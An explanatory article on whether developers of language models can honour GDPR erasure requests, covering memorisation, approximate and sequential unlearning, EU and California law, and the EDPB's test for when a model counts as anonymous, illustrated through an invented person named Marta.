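# Can AI developers honour erasure requests when repeated unlearning degrades their models?

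## The right to erasure and why a trained model is hard to edit

The right to erasure, also known as the right to be forgotten, lets a person require an organisation to delete the personal data it holds about them. In the European Union it rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a phone number or a line in a court report. The duty to delete falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. National data protection regulators, called supervisory authorities, enforce this duty.

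Article 17 does not let people delete whatever they dislike. A controller must erase data "without undue delay" if at least one of six grounds applies:

- it no longer needs the data for the purpose it had in collecting them;
- it relied on the person's consent, the person has withdrawn it, and no other legal basis remains;
- the person objects to the processing and the controller has no overriding reason to go on, or the person objects to direct marketing;
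- it processed the data unlawfully;
- some other law requires it to delete them;
- it collected them from a child through an online service.

Even then, the controller may keep data it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for legal claims, or for archiving, research and statistics that erasure would seriously impair. A controller that has published the data must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased.

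People use this right a great deal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, counted more than 500 final decisions about this right in its register of cross-border cases, more than on any other topic (*Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*, 2026).

Marta is an invented person with no public role. She moved house nine years ago, but about forty directory websites still list her old address. Fourteen years ago a local newspaper reported her conviction for a minor theft. The conviction is now spent, meaning that the law on rehabilitating offenders treats it as closed. A company then trained a chatbot on web text that included both items, so anyone who asks it about Marta may get the old address and the court case. She writes to the company and asks it to erase both.

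### Deleting a row, hiding a link, changing a model

If the company had held Marta's address in a customer database, erasing it would be simple. An engineer would find the row with her name, delete it, and search again to confirm that it was gone, leaving every other customer's row unchanged. Organisations still have difficulty with this in practice. When 32 supervisory authorities questioned 764 controllers in 2025, half of the responding authorities raised concerns about data that survived in back-ups, and several found controllers that lightly masked the data and treated that as deletion. But the row is stored in a specific place, so someone who makes the effort can find it.

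Search engines usually delist pages instead of erasing them. Since the EU Court of Justice's Costeja ruling in 2014, people have been able to ask a search engine to remove links from the results of a search for their name, though the pages themselves stay online. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), the data normally also remain in the search engine's own index and cache, and full erasure from the index is for exceptional cases. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* give the example of an article about John Smith's trip to Paris. After delisting, a search for his name no longer returns the article, but a search for "trip to paris" still does. Marta would have a fair chance of delisting, since Google's common reasons for it include pages that aggregate personal addresses and pages about spent convictions. The EDPB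 repeated in *Search engine delisting* (June 2026) that a delisted page may still turn up under other keywords.

Her request to the chatbot company differs from both cases. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that engineers have no clean way to find and remove one piece of information from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. The company can delete the newspaper article from its database of training data, but that doesn't change the finished model.

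Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the same information can also survive outside the weights, in the document collections a chatbot searches, in caches and in its stored memories of conversations. Engineers can delete those entries one by one, but the weights are harder to edit because of how training works.

### How a document gets into the weights

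A language model takes in some text and returns a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training starts from weights that carry no knowledge and improves them in a very large number of small steps. At each step the computer draws a batch of documents, measures how badly the model predicts them, and shifts the weights in the direction that would have made the prediction a little better:

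$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{x \in B_t} \nabla \ell(x;\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes all the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ the batch, $\ell(x;\theta_t)$ the prediction error on document $x$, and $\eta$ the step size. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ has one entry for every weight, so the newspaper's report on Marta shifts nearly all of the model's billions of weights, each by a tiny amount, in the same step as many other documents do.

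If the company recorded that shift and subtracted it later, some of the report's influence would remain. Once the report has moved the weights, the computer calculates every later gradient at the shifted position, so the report slightly and indirectly affects all the steps that follow.

The French supervisory authority, the CNIL, reached much the same view in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024). It found that each item of training data makes a diffuse contribution to a model, and that controllers do not generally seem able to identify the weights that correspond to a particular person. The CNIL made an exception for simpler models, such as support vector machines, which can contain some of their training examples outright. It also tied the finding to the state of the art at the time. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) still describes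 measuring one data point's influence on a model as an open problem.

### Memorisation

Training sometimes stores a passage in the weights in a way that lets the model reproduce it. This is called memorisation. If every document left only a diffuse trace, Marta would have little to complain about. Memorisation is uneven, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) collects earlier estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

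Repetition strongly affects which passages a model memorises. A passage that occurs once gives the weights one small push, which later steps may largely overwrite, while forty copies push them the same way forty times. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), researchers prompted models with the start of passages from their training data and checked whether the models correctly reproduced the next 50 tokens. The model Comma succeeded in 0.9% of attempts for passages that occurred once and 48.5% for passages that occurred ten times or more, though the second figure is rough because it covers only 26 passages. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tried to extract email addresses found in Enron's internal mail, which is often included in training data. They succeeded more often with larger models and with addresses that the training data repeated.

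The strength of the effect varies. In the model OLMo 3, the success rate rose only from 0.2% to 2.8% over the same range of repetition as for Comma. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which tested models trained further on a smaller dataset, frequency predicted poorly which personal details would leak. The survey of earlier work in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) nonetheless places repetition among the strongest factors, and reports that memorisation also grows with model size and prompt length.

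For Marta, this suggests that the address, which has forty copies, is much more likely to be in the weights than the court report, which one newspaper printed. However, it is more troubling if the model has memorised the report. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a definition under which a string is *k-eidetic memorised* if someone can extract it from the model and it occurs in at most *k* training examples. Memorisation is a concern when *k* is small, as for a unique name and phone number found in two or three documents, but not when *k* is very large, as for a common word.

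It is easy to misjudge whether a model has memorised Marta's address. A model that does not give the address as its most likely answer may still produce it on the twentieth attempt. A correct answer does not prove memorisation either, because a model can guess, for instance by inferring a likely city from a surname. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) addresses this with a matched comparison, which measures how probable the model makes the true text and how probable it makes similar text that was never in the training data. If Marta's real address scores no higher than a dozen invented ones in the same town, the correct answer was probably luck.

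### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, without fully retraining it. The data to unlearn are called the forget set. The data on which the model should keep its performance are called the retain set, formally defined as the rest of the training data.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out the goal by comparing three models. The original model, trained on all the data, has an output distribution $p_0$: for every prompt, the probabilities of its possible answers. The ideal model has the distribution $p^*$, and one gets it by training again from the beginning without the forget set. The unlearned model has the distribution $p_u$, and one gets it by altering the original in some cheaper way. Unlearning is then the search for

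$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; d(p, p^*)$$

where $d$ is some measure of the distance between two distributions and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that the chosen method can reach.

Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Xu and colleagues therefore require the unlearned weights to have the same probability distribution as the retrained weights over that randomness. Matching the retrained model's answers on a set of test prompts is not enough. Approximate unlearning aims only to come close to the retrained distribution, and practically every method for large language models that needs little compute is approximate.

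Utility is how well the model performs on everything outside the forget set. Marta's forty-one pages are a tiny share of a web-scale training set, and a model that never saw them would be just as good at translation or arithmetic. So $p^*$ has essentially the same utility as $p_0$. When a model gets noticeably worse after unlearning her data, the unlearning method caused the loss, not the absence of the data.

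The definition also does not fully match the right, because it concerns documents while Article 17 concerns information about a person. Suppose the company finds only thirty of the forty directory pages and puts those in the forget set. The ideal model has then trained on the other ten, so an unlearned model that matches it perfectly may still give out Marta's old address. Xu and colleagues warn of this kind of omission. Bogen and colleagues add that even removing every document does not guarantee what the model will output, because a model generalises beyond its training data.

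### Removal and suppression

A company that wants the chatbot to stop talking about Marta's conviction can either remove the information from the model's weights or suppress it, which leaves it in the weights but keeps it out of the outputs. One form of suppression is filtering, where a separate component blocks or rewrites prompts or answers. A developer can also suppress the information inside the model by training it to reply "I don't know" to questions about her. This training changes the weights but doesn't necessarily remove the information from them.

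Suppression resembles delisting more than removal does, because the usual question no longer brings up the data but a different question still might. Answers to ordinary questions do not show whether the data has been removed or only suppressed. Ren and colleagues classify methods by what their designers intend, then discuss evidence that many methods meant for removal may in practice work as suppression. They also suggest that suppression may be enough to keep a model from explaining something dangerous, whereas data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal. How much the law requires is disputed, as is when the GDPR applies to a model's weights at all.

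### One request after another

The week after Marta's request, someone else asks the company to erase a medical detail from an old forum post, and the week after that six more requests arrive. The GDPR gives every individual the right to erasure and sets no deadline for using it, so a company that trains on web text has to expect requests for as long as it offers the model. According to the CNIL, a controller has one month to respond, and can extend this by two more months if the requests are complex or numerous.

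For a database this is merely tedious, since the ten-thousandth deletion does no more harm to the other rows than the first. A model takes the edits one on top of another, which is known as sequential unlearning. If $D_k$ is the forget set of request $k$ and $U$ the unlearning method, then

$$\theta_k = U(\theta_{k-1}, D_k), \qquad \text{while the target is} \qquad \theta_k^* = A\big(D \setminus (D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_k)\big)$$

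where $A$ is the training procedure and $D$ the full training data. The target always starts afresh from clean data. The actual model starts from the previous edited one, with whatever error the earlier edits left in it, and an approximate method leaves some error nearly every time. Even an edit whose cost is too small to measure could matter after several thousand of them, depending on whether the errors cancel or add up. Grasshoff and colleagues report that performance can deteriorate exponentially as more data go, an effect that researchers call catastrophic unlearning.

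Retraining from scratch avoids the accumulated damage but is expensive. Bogen and colleagues note that thousands of people might make erasure requests, each requiring a new training run. They add that a developer could reduce the number of runs by batching requests, but might still have to retrain the same model many times. The developer can therefore pay for retraining, accept some degradation with each cheaper edit, or leave the weights unchanged and suppress the information in the model's outputs. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it unclear how far damage from unlearning can justify refusing a request, given that the law also protects the developer's freedom to conduct a business. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, and repeated unlearning could push a model below it.

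## What a valid erasure request obliges

Marta's letter does not have to cite an article of the GDPR or follow a set form. The company that receives it must work out whether a ground in Article 17(1) applies, whether an exception lets it keep the data, which other organisations it has to tell, and how soon it must answer. Suppose for now that the chatbot's weights contain her personal data, though lawyers and regulators disagree about this.

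### Finding a ground

The company never asked Marta for consent, so she has none to withdraw. Developers that train on web text usually rely on their "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which is a valid legal basis only if the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh the developer's. Article 21(1) lets people object to this processing on grounds relating to their particular situation. Marta might object that she is applying for jobs and that employers use the chatbot to look up candidates. The company must then stop using her data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests. If it cannot, Article 17(1)(c) requires it to erase her data.

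When the GDPR replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive in 2018, it moved the burden of showing compelling grounds from the person objecting to the controller. The company does not meet that burden merely by replying that it has weighed Marta's letter and prefers its own interests.

The passage of time can also give grounds for erasure. Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper notices about an auction of his property for unpaid debts. In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Costeja ruling, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a controller may start out processing accurate data lawfully and later lose the right to do so, once it no longer needs the data for its purpose. It is hard to call Marta's forty-one pages necessary for teaching a model language, because the model would learn just as well without them. This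 holds even if, as a developer could argue, a nine-year-old address serves that purpose as well as a new one.

Marta's legal claim is strongest for the court report, which occurs once in the training data, and weaker for the address, which occurs forty times. Article 10 of the GDPR allows the processing of data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. The CJEU held in *GC and Others* (Case C-136/17, 2019) that this covers press reports of investigations and trials, whether or not the court found that the person had committed the offence. The newspaper can rely on national exemptions for journalism. In *Google Spain* the CJEU thought that a search engine apparently could not, and a chatbot company is not obviously in a better position. Marta can therefore argue that the company processed the report unlawfully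 from the start, which is a separate ground for erasure under Article 17(1)(d).

If the chatbot gives her old address as her current one, the information is also inaccurate. The CJEU dealt with inaccurate information in *Case C-460/20* (2022), *TU and RE v Google*, where two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist articles criticising the group. The Court held that the person making the request must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, but does not need a court decision against the publisher. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that search engine operator must de-reference information*, the person need only provide the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them. Ulgen (2023), in *Case C-460/20, TU, RE v. Google LLC (C.J.E.U.)*, adds that the operator must check the merits of the request but need not investigate the facts or question the publisher, and that it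 must display a warning once it learns of court proceedings about the content. For Marta, an official certificate showing when she moved would probably be enough.

Some erasure duties arise without a request. During the pandemic, the Újpest district of Budapest collected data from other public bodies to find residents who might qualify for financial support. It failed to inform those residents properly, and the Hungarian supervisory authority ordered it to erase the data of eligible people who had never applied. Újpest objected that nobody had asked for erasure, but in *Case C-46/23* (2024) the CJEU sided with the authority. As Inside Privacy's *The CJEU ruled that supervisory authorities can order the deletion* explains, the Court read Article 17 as containing two independent duties, one to erase on request and one to erase unlawfully processed data. It also held that the power to order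 erasure covers data the controller obtained from someone other than the person concerned, which includes nearly everything in a web-scale training set. A developer that trained unlawfully therefore cannot assume that it only has to erase the data people ask it to erase.

### What the company may keep

The exceptions in Article 17(3) apply only "to the extent that processing is necessary" for one of the listed purposes. The relevant purpose for Marta's conviction is freedom of expression and information.

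The four complainants in *GC and Others* show the range of cases in which this exception can arise. One was a former local politician whom a satirical photomontage depicted as having an affair with the mayor she worked for. Another was a former press spokesman for the Church of Scientology. The third had been investigated over party funding, and the articles did not mention that the court later discharged him. The fourth had been sentenced to seven years in prison for sexual assaults on children. Google refused to delist the pages about all four, and the CNIL closed their complaints.

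The CJEU didn't decide the four cases itself. It held that a person's rights to privacy and data protection generally outweigh the public's interest in finding the information by searching their name, and that for sensitive data the search engine may keep the link only if strictly necessary for freedom of information. For old criminal proceedings, it listed factors to consider, including the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time elapsed, the person's role in public life and past conduct, and the consequences of publication for them. The factors we know about all favour Marta, who committed a minor theft fourteen years ago and has no public role. The man convicted of assaulting children has a much harder case, though the Court did not rule out his request.

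A search engine that may lawfully keep the link must still arrange the results so that the overall picture matches the person's current legal position, with pages about that position first. If the same reasoning applied to chatbots, one that was entitled to mention Marta's theft would also have to mention that her conviction is spent.

The exception for research and statistics is of limited use to a commercial developer, because removing forty-one pages from a web-scale dataset would not seriously impair anything. A university with a research model could argue that the only affordable way to remove the pages would wreck the model, but that argument concerns the method of erasure, which Article 17(3) does not clearly cover.

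Controllers often get these exceptions wrong. The EDPB reports that in the 2025 enforcement action, more than a dozen supervisory authorities saw difficulties with them, and some controllers applied an exception without looking at the individual case. Some online newspapers refused requests by citing freedom of expression but had no record of weighing it against the requester's rights.

### Telling everyone else

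Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, publishes telephone directories. In January 2019 a subscriber of another operator, Telenet, asked Proximus to leave his details out of them, and Proximus marked his record as confidential. Eighteen days later a routine data update from Telenet listed his details as public, and Proximus's system automatically put his number back into the directories. The Belgian authority fined Proximus 20,000 euros.

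In *Case C-129/21* (2022) the CJEU held that a request to be removed from a directory is an erasure request under Article 17. An authority may require the publisher to tell both the operator that supplied the data and the other directory publishers that received them that consent has been withdrawn. It may also order the publisher to take reasonable steps to inform search engines. The Court noted that there were few search engines in Belgium and that Google handled between 90% and 99% of searches, so informing them was hardly a burden.

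A model developer could easily repeat Proximus's mistake. It might delete Marta's pages from its training data, then collect the web again a year later for its next model, with the forty directory pages still online. To honour her request beyond one training run, the developer has to keep a list of people to exclude, which is itself personal data.

A company's duty to tell others about an erasure depends on how it distributes the model, and Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three cases. A company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access has to update only its own copy. A company that has given the weights to particular customers must tell each of them about the erasure under Article 19. The CNIL also expects it to send them an updated model and, if necessary, to require them by contract to use it. A company that has published the weights for anyone to download must take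 reasonable steps under Article 17(2) to inform other controllers, taking account of the available technology and the cost. Meta's Llama models have been downloaded more than a billion times, and Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has a copy of such a model. They also point out that users keep adapting and merging models, so a developer may not know which later models contain what its own model memorised.

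### No exception for effort

Article 17(1), which sets out the duty to erase, makes no allowance for cost or technical difficulty, and none of the five exceptions in Article 17(3) mentions either. The neighbouring duties to inform others do make such allowances. Article 17(2) takes account of technology and cost, and Article 19 excuses a controller from telling recipients if this "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". The natural inference is that a controller can plead cost against the duty to inform others but not against the duty to erase.

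The CNIL is nevertheless less strict about models. Grasshoff and colleagues quote its guidance as accepting that a controller may in principle reject a request that would require retraining, because retraining is so expensive. They contrast this with Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023), who argue that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee, and that a person can therefore demand it under Article 17.

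Article 17 has no cost exception, so the most likely support for the CNIL's position is proportionality. Recital 4 of the GDPR describes data protection as a right to be balanced against others, including the freedom to conduct a business. The CJEU relied on that recital in *GC and Others*, but only to explain an exception already in Article 17(3). In *Google Spain*, it held that a search engine's economic interest alone cannot justify a serious interference with someone's privacy.

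The developer's best reply is that removing a link costs Google very little, so the Court never had to consider a request as expensive as retraining a model. The developer could add that the damage from unlearning affects every user of the model, not just its own economic interest. In *Google Spain*, the CJEU did count the interests of internet users, but it meant their interest in finding the information itself, and it is hard to see who needs Marta's old address.

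The ground she relies on also matters. "Compelling legitimate grounds" in Article 21 is an open standard, and a company could try to argue that the cost of retraining meets it. If the company processed the court report unlawfully, no such balancing test applies.

A company could also avoid the question of cost by saying that it cannot find Marta in the model. Under Article 11 a controller need not collect extra information just to identify someone, and under Article 12(2) it may decline to act if it shows that it cannot identify the person. The CNIL's guidance suggests that in most cases a controller may be in this position with a model. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of these provisions would give developers a dangerous loophole. Marta can narrow it by sending the company the questions she typed and the answers she got, because Article 11 restores her rights if she supplies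 information that identifies her.

### One month, and refusing outright

Article 12(3) sets the one-month deadline, and a company that wants two more months must tell Marta why within the first month. If it refuses her request, it must give its reasons within a month and tell her that she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. The EDPB found that some controllers did neither. A developer that trains a new model once a year cannot rely on the next one to meet even the extended three-month deadline.

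While a controller is still deciding, the EDPB suggests restricting the processing under Article 18, which broadly means storing the data without otherwise using them. A filter that blocks answers about Marta would be the nearest equivalent in a chatbot.

Article 12(5) lets a controller charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act when requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because of their repetitive character". The controller has to prove that they are. The provision covers requests "from a data subject", meaning one person, so a developer that receives one request each from ten thousand people cannot call them excessive on the basis of their total number. "Excessive" describes what the person asks for and how often, and the provision does not mention how difficult the controller's own system makes it to comply.

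### How controllers erase in practice

The EDPB published the results of its enforcement action in February 2026. The authorities had contacted 7,943 controllers. Fewer than a tenth answered, and more than half of the answers came from public bodies, so the results provide little direct evidence about AI developers. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated overall compliance as "average". The report is useful here because controllers with ordinary databases already struggle with versions of the problems that a model poses.

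Back-ups are the closest parallel. The EDPB accepts that it is not always wise to alter a back-up, since an organisation may need it intact after a ransomware attack. But the organisation should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again, as far as possible, to any system it restores. Many controllers had no procedure for this. Some waited until a newer back-up overwrote the old one, while others replaced the deleted entries with random characters. One authority could not tell whether a controller that deleted data in stages over long periods was acting "without undue delay". The EDPB may issue guidance on what the phrase means for back-ups.

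A developer that wants to collect requests and apply them all at the next training run is asking for much the same tolerance. Modifying a model for each request is at least as disruptive as editing a back-up, which supports the developer's case. But the delay is harder to justify, because hardly anyone reads a stored back-up, whereas the chatbot goes on answering questions about Marta until the new model replaces it.

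Several authorities found controllers that could not say how long they needed their data. One controller applied the longest retention period for any of its activities to all of them. A controller that does not know when it stops needing data cannot judge an erasure request made on the ground that the data is no longer needed. A developer that keeps its web text indefinitely for future models must also work out when it will stop needing that text. The EDPB singled out a "data deletion matrix" as good practice, a table that lists each type of data with its legal basis and retention period.

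Many controllers anonymise data instead of deleting them, often so they can keep using the data for statistics. That can be legitimate, since the GDPR does not apply to information that no longer relates to an identifiable person. But several authorities found controllers that had only lightly masked the data, which leaves the person identifiable. The EDPB also cites the CJEU's judgment in *Nowak* (2017), which treated erasing a copy of an exam script as destroying it. Training a chatbot to say "I don't know" about Marta is closer to masking her data than to destroying them.

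The report also describes controllers that let people close an account or delete an app and believed this satisfied an erasure request, although the data stayed in their internal systems. The EDPB recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. That is simple enough for a database, but Grasshoff and colleagues report that there is no standard way to check approximate unlearning.

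### Could a chatbot be treated like a search engine?

The one promising argument left to developers is that the CJEU has already adapted data protection law to a technology that cannot comply with it literally.

Search engines index sensitive data about huge numbers of people without asking them. In *GC and Others* the CJEU found it "scarcely conceivable" that an operator would seek everyone's consent first. It is difficult to see how web search could have been lawful if the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data had applied to search engines in full from the outset. The Court held that the restrictions do apply, but within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a link when the person concerned asks it to.

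A company that trains a model on billions of web pages has the same difficulty with consent, and could fairly ask for the same solution. The remedy also carries over quite well. In *Google Spain*, the CJEU was concerned that a search for someone's name produces a structured overview of their life, which a stranger could hardly have put together otherwise. A chatbot that answers "Who is Marta?" produces such an overview in one paragraph. A filter that blocks the answer deals with that harm much as delisting does, and the Court wrote of links that the operator must have "erased" from the list of results, although the pages stayed up. *Proximus* gives a little more support, because the company answered an erasure request by changing a code in its database and the CJEU did not object. However, the Court was asked whether the man had made an erasure request, and it did not rule on whether changing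 the code satisfied it.

Filtering also fits the territorial limits of the right, because a developer can switch a filter on for users in the EU, whereas an edit to the weights changes the model for everyone. The CNIL had fined Google for refusing to delist pages on every version of its search engine worldwide. In *Google v CNIL* (2019) the CJEU held that EU law does not require worldwide delisting, partly because many countries outside the EU do not recognise a right to delisting or approach it differently. Google had to delist on the versions for EU member states and take measures that at least seriously discourage users in the EU from getting round the delisting. National authorities may still order worldwide delisting under their own standards.

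The analogy has a serious weakness because the two companies leave different things in place. When Google delists the newspaper article, the newspaper's page stays online. The newspaper decided to publish it and has its own right to free expression, and Marta can ask it to remove the page. The Court relied on this division in *GC and Others*, reasoning that a search engine is responsible for referencing a page, not for sensitive data on a page that somebody else published. When a developer filters its chatbot's answers, the developer's own copy remains, in weights that it produced from data it selected and downloaded, and Marta has no separate publisher to ask.

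The word "capabilities" also gives developers less room than it seems to. It described what a search engine can do about other people's pages, whereas developers would be using it to describe a limit that comes from how they built their own product. If that were enough, a controller could reduce its duties by choosing a system that is difficult to edit. Article 25 of the GDPR weighs against this, since it requires controllers to design their systems with data protection in mind. The CJEU also rejected Google's argument that a search engine is not a controller because it has no control over the data on other people's pages, and a developer has considerably more control over its own product than Google had over those pages.

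So the analogy is more useful for deciding when a developer has to act than for deciding what it may leave in the weights. It reasonably supports checking on request instead of screening every document in advance, and blocking answers to questions about a named person as at least part of the response. It gives little reason to excuse the company from deleting the pages about Marta from its stored training data, which it can do as easily as Google can remove a link. None of the six judgments concerned a trained model. Further rulings on erasure may change these conclusions, and in February 2026 the EDPB listed five cases pending before the CJEU, including one about a Belgian diocese's baptism register.

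### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask larger businesses to delete their personal information. AB 1008, adopted in September 2024 and in force since January 2025, amended the Act to make clear that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This definition depends on what a system can output, so a Californian does not have to show where in the weights the data are. The statute settles for California whether an AI model can contain personal information, a question on which European lawyers still disagree.

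The deletion right is narrower than Article 17. It covers only information that the business collected from the consumer, and the Act's definition of personal information excludes much that is lawfully public, including government records and information from widely distributed media. If Marta lived in Los Angeles, the chatbot company could reply that it took her address from directory websites and her conviction from a newspaper, not from her. She would have a stronger claim to deletion of information that she had typed into the chatbot and that the company had then used for training.

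A Californian business has 45 days to respond, and can extend this once by another 45. It must also tell the companies to which it sold or shared the data to delete their copies, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The statute allows it to keep information for purposes such as security, free speech, legal obligations and some internal uses that the consumer would expect. The state's regulations are more accommodating than the EDPB on practical matters. A business may de-identify the information instead of deleting it, and may leave information in a back-up until it restores the back-up or next uses it for a commercial purpose. AB 1008 does not specify how a company should delete information from a model, or mention retraining.

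## Whether a trained model contains personal data

The GDPR has no counterpart to California's AB 1008, so the chatbot company can still reply that its model contains none of Marta's data. It can't say the same of its training data, because the stored web pages contain her name, her old address and the court report. The company has to treat those pages like any other file containing personal data. But the GDPR applies only to personal data, so if the model's weights contain none, Article 17 gives Marta no right to have them changed. The company can then delete the forty-one pages from its dataset and leave the model as it is.

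*Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a Wolters Kluwer critique of a German copyright ruling, separates the stages of training. A developer that collects and cleans text makes ordinary copies on its disks. During training, the computer mostly holds short-lived copies in memory and overwrites them as it goes. The weights left at the end are a different object, so showing that they contain anything about the person requesting erasure takes a separate argument.

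### Two answers from 2024

In July 2024, two data protection authorities published different views on whether language models contain personal data. The Hamburg authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that they store none. It reasoned that a surname may be split into two or three fragments, called tokens, that also occur in unrelated words, and that training leaves only statistical relations between tokens in the weights. The CJEU has treated identifiers such as IP addresses as personal data, but the Hamburg authority found that neither tokens nor the relations between them point to a particular person in that way. It also doubted that people were reasonably likely to use attacks that extract training data. It concluded that people can direct rights of access, correction or erasure only at the inputs and outputs of the system around the model, not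 at the model itself.

The CNIL was less categorical, holding that people must be able to exercise their rights over the training dataset, and also over the model unless it is anonymous. On the Hamburg view, Marta could ask the company to delete the pages and to stop the chatbot from giving out her address, perhaps with a filter. On the CNIL's view, she might also be entitled to have the model's weights changed.

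The token argument is the weaker half of Hamburg's case. A compressed copy of a telephone directory contains no legible names, but it isn't anonymous, because anyone with the right software can recover them. Similarly, if a model prints Marta's address when someone types her name, it makes no difference to her that the model processed the address in fragments.

The argument about effort is better, but it depends on facts that vary by model and by passage. The model Comma, for instance, reproduced often-repeated passages far more readily than passages that occurred once, so a single answer for all language models is hard to defend.

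### The test for an anonymous model

Noting that national regulators had no common position, the Irish supervisory authority asked in September 2024 for an EU-wide opinion on whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model.

Some models contain personal data by design, such as a model trained on one person's voice recordings to imitate that person, or one built to answer questions about particular people from its training data. For other models, the EDPB reasons that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects. These look nothing like the original documents, but someone may still be able to extract the information. Information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that only a machine can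 read.

A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone obtaining that data from it is insignificant. This applies both to extracting the data directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface, and to obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

Both must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a developer cannot rely on a low average. If a training set contained a million one-off passages, each about a different person, and the model reproduced them at Comma's rate of 0.9%, someone could recover passages about roughly 9,000 people. A single one of those passages may be enough for the model to fail the test.

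The word "insignificant" comes from the CJEU's *Breyer* judgment (2016), which concerned website operators that log visitors' IP addresses. The Court considered the risk of identification insignificant if the law prohibits the means of identification or if using them would take disproportionate time, money and labour. The EDPB does not set a percentage threshold, so two authorities could disagree about whether the same 0.9% is insignificant.

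An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include how unique and precise the training records are, how the developer releases the model, what extra information an attacker would need and what it would cost to get, and how the technology is developing. The extra information matters a good deal for those 9,000 people, because the researchers in the Comma experiments typed in the start of each passage. Someone who has the first half of a court report can usually find the second half without a chatbot, so a developer could fairly argue that the figure overstates the risk. But court reports follow a formula, and a stranger can often guess how one begins.

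The same model may count as anonymous in one setting but not in another. The EDPB accepts that an authority may require less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of a public one, which unknown people may attack with unknown methods. The developer must still allow for unintended access, so a company that keeps its weights on its own servers should presumably consider what would happen if someone stole them.

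The EDPB says that measures on a model's outputs, such as filters, can make it less likely that people obtain personal data through queries, but may have no effect on direct extraction. Filters therefore help with only half of the test, and adding one can't make a model anonymous if its weights would readily yield people's data.

### What the developer has to show

The developer has to prove its case. If an authority reads the documentation and still cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, the EDPB considers that it may find a breach of the duty of accountability in Article 5(2). Ideally, the authority should find the following on file:

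- any data protection impact assessment, or the decision that the developer did not need one, and the advice of its data protection officer;
- the measures it took against identification for each source of training data, with the web addresses, and the threats it had in mind;
- the ratio of training data to model parameters, with an analysis of its effect on the model;
- who tested the model, when and how, and what they found;
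- what it told the companies that deploy the model, or the people concerned, about the remaining risks.

The EDPB also wants authorities to look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed irrelevant personal data before training, and above all whether it used techniques such as differential privacy. Differential privacy adds carefully measured noise during training, so that no single record can affect the result much. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any particular outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. For $k$ records about the same person, the bound grows to

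$$e^{k\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.1 for Marta's single court report and about 55 for the forty directory pages. A guarantee that protects her conviction well may therefore hardly protect her address. The developer could calculate the guarantee per person instead of per page, but it would first have to work out which pages are about the same person.

An authority should look for tests against known attacks, such as membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. But passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the testers tried. Developers cannot remove this limit, because a new attack may succeed where the known ones failed.

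The developer has a strong reason to show that its model is anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model if that operation involves no personal data, even if the training was unlawful. If the developer cannot show that the model is anonymous, the data protection authority can consider corrective measures against it.

### From the whole model to one person

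The test determines whether the GDPR applies to the model at all, not whether the model contains anything about Marta. The model might fail because someone can extract a stranger's phone number from it, and the company might still find nothing of Marta's to erase.

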